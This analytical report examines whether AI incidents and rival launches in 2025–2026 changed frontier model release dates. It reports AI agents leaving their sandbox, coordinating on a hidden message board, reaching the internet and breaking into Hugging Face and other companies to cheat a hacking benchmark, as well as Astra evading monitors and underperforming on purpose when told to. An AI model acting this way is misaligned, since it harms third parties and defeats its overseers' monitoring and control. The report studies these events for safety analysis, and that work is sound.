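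OpenAI changed ChatGPT in response to the lawsuit and other reports of users in distress. It launched parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the Raines sued. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal investigation that describes other changes. OpenAI consulted mental health experts and redirected some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. In October it announced changes to GPT-5 that made answers falling short of its mental health guidance 65% less frequent. By then it had estimated that hundreds of thousands of users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

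OpenAI made all these changes to products that were already on sale. GPT-5 had come out 19 days before the lawsuit, and GPT-5.1 replaced it on 12 November, 78 days after. OpenAI had not announced an earlier date for GPT-5.1, so a delay is possible, but there is no evidence of one. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, the same day it was sued again, this time over a murder and suicide in Connecticut.

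### Espionage with Claude

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The company judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the attacks. The attackers had convinced Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned accounts and alerted victims and the authorities.

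Anthropic released its next flagship, Claude Opus 4.5, on 24 November, 11 days after the disclosure. September is a more useful starting point, because Anthropic learned then that spies were misusing the programming skills of an earlier model. About two weeks later, on 29 September, it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model with stronger programming skills that it described as the best coding model in the world.

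In its disclosure, Anthropic asked why anyone should keep developing and releasing models that attackers could misuse on this scale, and answered that defenders needed the same abilities. Developers can use this argument after almost any cyberattack, and it favours releasing the next model sooner. Anthropic did tighten its detection of misuse, and it banned the accounts. Under O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, the bans count as a restriction on particular users, the mildest response listed.

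### DeepSeek and a promise to hurry

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. It came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at a much lower price. American technology shares fell sharply on 27 January. Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. BGR guessed in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* that he meant o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model.

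Altman did not name the releases. The first candidate was o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, which OpenAI launched on 31 January, 11 days after R1. R1 made no visible difference to that date. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Windows Central that OpenAI had finished o3-mini and would release it in "~a couple of weeks". The launch came exactly two weeks later. Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* also gives the end of January as the existing plan.

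The full o3 is harder to judge because OpenAI kept changing its plans. In mid-February Altman dropped the separate launch of o3 and said its technology would go into GPT-5. On 4 April he reversed that decision, and o3 came out on 16 April, 78 days after his promise to speed things up. Pressure from DeepSeek may have contributed to the reversal, but Altman cited technical difficulties and the chance to improve GPT-5. OpenAI's wish to move faster in response to R1 is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it did so.

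### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it went to the top of LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks models by users' votes. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days later. On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and asking for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI had declared code reds before, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company used them to focus on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) traces earlier ones to competition from DeepSeek and Claude.

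The code red was also a pause, but unlike the pauses safety advocates ask for, it was meant to get better models to users sooner. OpenAI planned for it to last eight weeks and put off advertising, new shopping features and some work on agents during that time. Altman also wanted side projects such as the video generator Sora to stop. None of OpenAI's responses to incidents in 2025 is known to have halted so much work for so long.

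GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 10 days after the memo and 23 days after Gemini 3. The technology news site The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release it later in December but moved it up under pressure from competitors, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*. The Verge's sources gave 9 December as the new target. If they were right about the original plan, OpenAI brought the launch forward by between one and 20 days.

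OpenAI executives told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. Selected customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, and Kahn inferred that OpenAI had finished it before the memo (*OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025).

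That evidence shows that OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in ten days, but a company can finish a model for its own reasons and still launch it a week or two early because of a rival. According to the Journal's investigation, cited in Low, some employees had asked for a later release so that they could improve the model, and executives overruled them. The Journal does not say that those employees were worried about safety, or give the date they preferred. It seems likely, but is not proven, that OpenAI moved the launch forward by a few days to about three weeks.

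### Days gained and days lost

The table shows the number of days from each event to the next major model release by the developer under pressure. The last column gives what is publicly known about a planned release date.

| Event in 2025 | Type | Next model | Days | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, 20 January | Rival | o3-mini, 31 January | 11 | End of January, set before R1 |
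| GPT-4o rollback, 28 April | Incident | GPT-5, 7 August | 101 | "A few months" from 4 April |
| Blackmail test, 22 May | Incident | Claude Opus 4, same day | 0 | None published |
| Grok's posts, 8 July | Incident | Grok 4, 9 July | 1 | Just after 4 July |
| Raine lawsuit, 26 August | Incident | GPT-5.1, 12 November | 78 | None published |
| Espionage disclosure, 13 November | Incident | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 11 | None published |
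| Gemini 3, 18 November | Rival | GPT-5.2, 11 December | 23 | Reportedly later in December |

The wait between each event and the company's next release mainly reflected where the company was in its release cycle, as in 2023 and 2024. Most of these models were nearly finished when the incident or rival's launch happened. The two longest waits followed incidents, but so did the shortest ones, so the intervals don't show that developers release faster after a rival's launch than after an incident.

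An incident can't have delayed a launch by more than the time between the developer learning of it and the launch. That limit is about a day for Grok 4 and about ten weeks for Opus 4.5, counting from September. For GPT-5 it is 101 days, which is too long to be informative.

No incident in 2025 has a documented effect on the date of a flagship release. Competition probably sped up one release, GPT-5.2, by a small amount. So the evidence that rivals sped up releases is only a little better than the evidence that incidents slowed them down. The difference is clearer in the companies' stated intentions. Altman said publicly in January that he would bring releases forward, and in December he reorganised much of his company to respond to a competitor. As far as the public record shows, no developer announced in 2025 that an incident would delay its next flagship.

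### Did the rules change instead?

Someone who thinks the incidents mattered could reply that they changed testing and the rules for products, rather than release dates. The GPT-4o case is the best test of this because OpenAI wrote down what it would do differently.

OpenAI declared a "code orange" over the flattery problem, its second-highest level of alarm judging by the name, and assigned more people to it. According to the Journal's investigation, OpenAI also changed training to stop user feedback from having too strong an influence. When it launched GPT-5, it described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and published test results for sycophancy. Many users hated the colder tone, and Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Commercial pressure therefore partly undid the correction, although the version that returned was not the one from April.

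By December OpenAI was again seeking growth from the kind of data that had caused the trouble. In the code red memo Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. According to people who had worked on GPT-4o, training on such signals had greatly increased how often people used ChatGPT, and some staff had warned that relying on them too heavily could make the model unsafe. OpenAI said it now balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. That may well be true, and using the signals again did not break any promise, but the company felt able to return to the method only months after restraining it.

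OpenAI's promise that bad behaviour could block a launch mattered most for release dates, but there is no public case of OpenAI using that power in 2025. The promise may still have had an effect later, because a rule of this kind adds only some testing time until a model fails, and by then few people will connect the delay with the original incident. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as one reason to stop a launch. However, the Hugging Face break-in was a much more recent reason for strictness, and OpenAI has not said how much the older promise contributed.

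## January to June 2026: the strongest models go to selected users first

The first big scandal of 2026, like most of the earlier ones, was about a feature. People on X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and the chatbot was posting the results in public. In April, Anthropic took the new step of withholding its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of what the model could do in tests, without waiting for a public accident.

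### Grok's sexualised images

AI Forensics, a research group, studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", most of whom appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. On 2 January, Grok's account posted an admission that lapses in safeguards had produced pictures of minors in minimal clothing, according to a Reuters story in ARY News, *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). The admission came from the chatbot rather than an executive, so it is weak evidence of what xAI knew or was fixing.

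Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could lead to fines or restrictions on the service. The National (2026) reported that British ministers said they would back Ofcom if it decided to block X altogether. Britain's data protection regulator had also contacted X and xAI, and Ireland's online safety regulator was discussing the images with the European Commission.

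Newswav reported that by 15 January X had limited Grok's image creation and editing to paying users and said it had stopped the tool from putting real people into revealing clothes. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports from that morning that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the changes but continued its investigation.

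X introduced its measures 13 days after the admission, and paying customers kept the image tool throughout. In 2024, Google had withdrawn Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people for 188 days over a much less harmful fault. There is no public evidence that the Grok scandal delayed xAI's next language model. As with Gemini, fixing the image tool should not have required retraining a language model.

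### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, the company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, even though automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times.

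Project Glasswing gave the model to people who could fix such flaws. Anthropic launched it with 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the arrangement a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

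Anthropic said it gave the model to selected users first because of the model's measured ability. It cited no accident and did not mention the espionage campaign it had disclosed five months earlier. It argued that similar abilities would soon spread to people who would not use them safely, so defenders had to start work at once.

The British government's AI Security Institute confirmed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Simon Willison, an independent developer, wrote that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026).

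Anthropic intended to offer models this capable to everyone eventually, but first it wanted filters that could detect and block the most dangerous answers. It planned to try the filters on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was out by 23 April. According to ITPro, Anthropic had experimented with reducing the model's hacking abilities.

### A comparable model 16 days later

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and to outside developers the next day (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). It had released GPT-5.4 only six weeks earlier (Goldman, 2026).

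GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder noted that the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack, in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected. In later tests, the AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved.

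Judging by the first set of scores, a comparable model became generally available after 16 days. But the public did not get all of its abilities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the ordinary version declining to write a working attack on a published flaw, while the version for vetted defenders wrote one.

OpenAI had introduced this form of trusted access in February, according to The Machine Herald (2026). From 7 May it had three levels. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and vetted defenders got fewer refusals for work such as analysing malicious software. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorised attempts to break into their own systems. It still refused some requests, such as those for help stealing passwords.

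GPT-5.5-Cyber differed little from ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to do better on every test. Restricting it therefore kept the extra permissions from the public but did not delay a more capable model. Anthropic had restricted the model itself, Mythos, and had admitted fewer users. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that roughly 40 organisations were using Mythos, while Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* describes OpenAI opening its security models to thousands of developers.

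### How a head start could reduce attacks

The argument for giving defenders a model first is that their work takes longer than attackers' work. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a fix, ship it, and wait for people to install it. If both sides get a better model on the same day, both work faster, but people don't install updates any sooner, so the attacker may be ready earlier and have more weeks to strike. If defenders get the model first, they can ship some fixes before attackers catch up.

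Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, turned this argument into a game with three players. The AI lab moves first and chooses *W*, the number of weeks for which only the defender has the new model. Then the defender and the attacker each take one action a week, and every action has a chance of success that depends on which model that side is using. An attacker with a finished exploit can strike every week, doing less damage as more people install the fix. The researchers worked backwards from the last week to find each side's best strategy. They then chose the *W* that gave the lab the highest payoff:

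payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of a week's delay × *W*)

Defender's welfare here means the damage from attacks, counted as a loss, minus the cost of the defender's own work.

An action with probability *p* of succeeding each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. In the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview, the weekly chance is 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so an attacker with that model needs about seven weeks for both. A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to find the flaw, write and test a fix, and ship it. An attacker still using the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve weeks, so on average the defender ships the fix before that attacker has an exploit, although full installation takes another nine weeks.

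When both attackers and defenders have Mythos Preview, the modelled attack frequency is 0.34. Giving it to defenders while attackers stay one generation behind lowers the frequency by just under a quarter, to 0.26. Withholding the new model from everyone does not give defenders this lead. For Mythos Preview, the lab's best choice of *W* is 24 weeks, which gives a frequency of 0.27.

These results depend on some strong assumptions:

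- There is only one lab, and attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere.
- Each side can see how far the other has got.
- The attacker wants only to do damage and pays nothing to attack.
- The game covers at most three flaws and lasts 48 weeks.
- Fixes reach all users in nine weeks, a figure based on an industry average.

Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate the chances of success from test results. Nobody measured those chances directly, and the researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves. When they varied the chances of success to reflect disagreement among the simulated experts, early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95% of runs. The general recommendation is therefore more reliable than the figure of 168 days, but every run assumed a single lab.

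In reality, OpenAI released a comparable model after less than a tenth of that time. The defenders' head start was probably longer than 16 days, because many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement and because GPT-5.5's safeguards would have hindered some attackers. Landolt and colleagues cite one sign that partners used the time well. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. No one can tell how many attacks those fixes prevented.

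### The US government stops Fable 5

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests, passed most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier.

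At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone's access to both models late that evening (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Other Claude models stayed available.

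The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also said that the Commerce Department's AI testers had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

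According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department based the controls on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when a product might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

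Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department treated sending a prompt to a model over the internet as a kind of export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

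On 26 June the department exempted selected American partners from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

The government's stop was shorter than Anthropic's voluntary one but much more disruptive. Anthropic chose its own timing in April, before the public relied on the model, and defenders kept their access. The government gave almost no notice, and for the first two weeks it also cut defenders off from Mythos 5. That loss of access made the order resemble the total embargo in Landolt and colleagues' model, under which defenders gain no advantage.

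Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 is a closer parallel, because the formal order was also narrower than the shutdown that followed. Neither order stopped training, but the American one led Anthropic to promise government testers more access to important new models before broad release, which could delay later launches.

Voluntary and state-imposed restrictions also became harder to tell apart. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it was complying with a government request, not an order. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, but refusing would presumably have looked risky two weeks after the action against Anthropic.

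### Delay, marketing or scarce computing power

The 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 look like a real delay to public access. In April, Anthropic had a working model that its partners were already using, but it was unwilling to sell it to everyone and said it lacked the necessary safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. It launched Fable 5 with filters that it admitted were too broad, because it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could.

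Still, the 63 days may not all have been delay, since some of that time may have gone into ordinary development. Anthropic had never published a launch date for Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was a different product at less than half the price. It seems fair to estimate that the model's abilities, rather than any incident, delayed the release by up to about two months. No one can show that the incidents of 2023 to 2025 caused as long a delay.

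Sceptics thought the restriction was advertising. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", according to The Machine Herald, though he was a direct competitor. *Behold Mythos!* describes observers who suspected Anthropic of trying to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology, but calls the split release reasonable. The best evidence for the sceptics is GPT-5.5, a model with similar scores that OpenAI sold to the public behind filters. This suggests that Anthropic could have done the same sooner. But tests by the AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, showed that the abilities were real.

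Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. The evidence is good for June, when Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks and said the model would become a standard part of those plans again once capacity allowed. Customers who paid by usage had no such limit. When Fable 5 came back in July, subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it. The evidence for April is only indirect. Mythos Preview's listed price, which partners paid once their credits ran out, was two and a half times Fable 5's. If that price reflected the cost of running the model, a general launch might have been impractical even without safety concerns. But a shortage of computing power does not explain why Anthropic blocked hacking requests in Fable 5 while allowing them for Glasswing partners. Safety explains that better, and Anthropic gave similar reasons when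 it paused general releases again in November.

The models on general sale kept improving while Mythos Preview was restricted. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both came out in April, and Opus 4.8 was available by the time Fable 5 launched. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the British expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released six weeks earlier. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 during the 19 days without Fable 5.

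## July to early September 2026: models break into outside systems and training is paused

In April, Anthropic held back a model because attackers might misuse it. In July, OpenAI found that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, with no attacker involved. Over the following weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training, and OpenAI slowed work on its next flagship, Astra. By early September, both companies were launching new models again.

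### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well several of its models could hack. It gave them ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to reach a hidden answer. To see their full ability, it ran them without all the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI intended each agent (a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself) to work alone and offline, but the agents got round both restrictions. OpenAI published this sequence of events in August:

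| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service. The service becomes an unofficial message board. |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet. |
| 4 to 8 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the board, and resumes its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents have a new board and are online again. |
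| 9 July | Agents break into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials online and break into the company's servers. |
| 13 to 19 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network and take full control of a research cluster. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the tests. |
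| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

The agents were trying to cheat. The ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the hidden answer, but some had read online that the test also checked how a model had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

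OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July crash did not know how serious the problem was. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

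An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models launched in June, played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI did not withdraw Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the break-in. If so, withdrawing Sol would have done little good, because the danger lay in OpenAI's own research systems, where the company also made its first cuts.

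### Similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported that three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had run the tests with Irregular, an outside testing company, and a misunderstanding between them had left the test environment open to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access.

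Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into one company's application and stopped after detecting that it had left the exercise.

Anthropic published a longer review on 9 September and added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. In July it had thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, but by September it believed that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. This kind of fault could delay a release for longer, because correcting a model's behaviour may need more training, whereas a developer can close an internet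 connection in a day.

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported further unauthorised actions by models in tests where it had deliberately given them internet access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, but a human rejected the code. Investigators found no real-world harm.

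Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes that incident, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, but this did not become public until September, when Google confirmed it (Willison, 2026). The first break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models came before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, but they could not affect a release schedule until someone noticed them.

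### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The restriction was broad because a model learning to program normally has to run the code it writes. OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then examined each piece of paused research separately. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the break-in.

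The second measure was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring.

OpenAI has not given the dates of this pause, but it had probably begun by the end of July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, written in the week after the disclosure, reports that Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause training. At the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August, an OpenAI employee said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

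The longest stop affected OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The run was still on hold on 18 August, while the company ran smaller experiments to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. The hold lasted longer than the two-week pause, but no more than 40 days if it was a response to the alert of 19 July.

Fortune (2026) called this the first time that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, but the company had described a smaller pause a few weeks earlier. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the break-in, it said it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

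OpenAI has not published a figure for the total effect of these stops. The new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so a company with a fixed number of chips, all used for monitored work, can do about a sixth less of that work. The effect on training is smaller because the 20% estimate does not cover all the computing that training requires.

### Astra's hacking ability

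On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which gave it a second reason to slow down. It said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

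Astra had played no part in the break-in, and its abilities would have raised the same problem even if the break-in had never happened. Under its safety framework, first published in 2023, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at this level until it had worked out stronger safeguards. It therefore stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, rather than only in training and testing.

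When OpenAI slowed Astra, it was following a kind of rule that Anthropic, its main rival, had weakened that February. Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's control of them. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in its revised framework that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model over its hacking ability. The earlier case of Mythos Preview was slightly different because Anthropic withheld a working model from the public, while OpenAI slowed one it was still developing.

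On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet moved to more secure systems. On 1 September OpenAI said that further tests had confirmed the Critical rating. In one, Astra had taken control of a computer through a well-protected web browser, using previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release because of added safeguards; the model's abilities had not changed. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the break-in, in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

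GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. OpenAI gave a small group of testers the model's most advanced hacking abilities and told ordinary users to expect the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Part of the burden of caution therefore fell on users after the launch, when safeguards blocked or interrupted their tasks.

OpenAI launched Astra while still investigating a safety problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, says that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes could, for example by deliberately underperforming on a test without being detected. According to Axios, the company called this decline serious. But OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did such things unprompted. Anthropic had made a similar choice when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

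### How much of Astra's delay came from the break-in?

OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over the previous several weeks. This is better evidence than exists for any flagship in the previous three years, because the developer acknowledged delaying the release after an incident. But OpenAI did not say when Astra would otherwise have come out or how much of the delay was due to the break-in.

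OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 46 days before Astra's launch, so the break-in can have delayed the launch by at most 46 days. Astra's hacking ability can account for at most about 27 of those days. The two periods overlap, and both figures are upper limits rather than estimates of the actual delay.

The order of events shows that the break-in interrupted Astra's training. *Path to Astra* says that the two-week pause after the incident covered "certain training for Astra". If that pause began in July, as Altman's remarks suggest, it started before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's abilities, so the break-in must have caused at least the first part of the pause.

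The two weeks lost in training may have postponed Astra's launch by less than that, or not at all, if its safeguards were finished after its training. OpenAI said the delay in August gave it time to strengthen and test protections against misuse by hackers and unauthorised actions by the model, which suggests that the safeguards were finished last.

But those safeguards were also partly a response to the break-in. Astra's abilities made protection against misuse necessary, and the Hugging Face case had shown that protection against unauthorised actions was missing. OpenAI's framework would have required both for a Critical model, but without such a recent failure the company might have accepted weaker versions or interpreted its own rule more loosely. The break-in could even have saved some time in August, because OpenAI had already started building better isolation and monitoring by the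 time Astra needed them.

On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise describes the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve. OpenAI had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it would look better preparing for a powerful new model than reacting to an accident.

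Astra's own abilities probably caused most of the delay, and the break-in probably added between zero and about two weeks. This is a judgement about causes that worked together, and the only firm upper limit on the break-in's share is the 46 days.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic took longer to disclose what it had stopped. On 30 July, it said it had halted hacking tests that could reach the internet. On 14 August, according to Axios, it said a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had also paused some training.

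Anthropic had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models "for several weeks". An environment is a simulated setting where a model practises a kind of task, such as repairing a program. During the pause, the company built software to detect when a model was trying to break out of an environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some of the riskier environments still needed manual checks or a newer version of the detector.

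Anthropic had also paused hacking tests of unreleased models. Its own tests stopped only briefly, and outside partners could resume theirs after the company asked them to follow stricter rules, which included blocking internet access by default and checking that each task could be solved.

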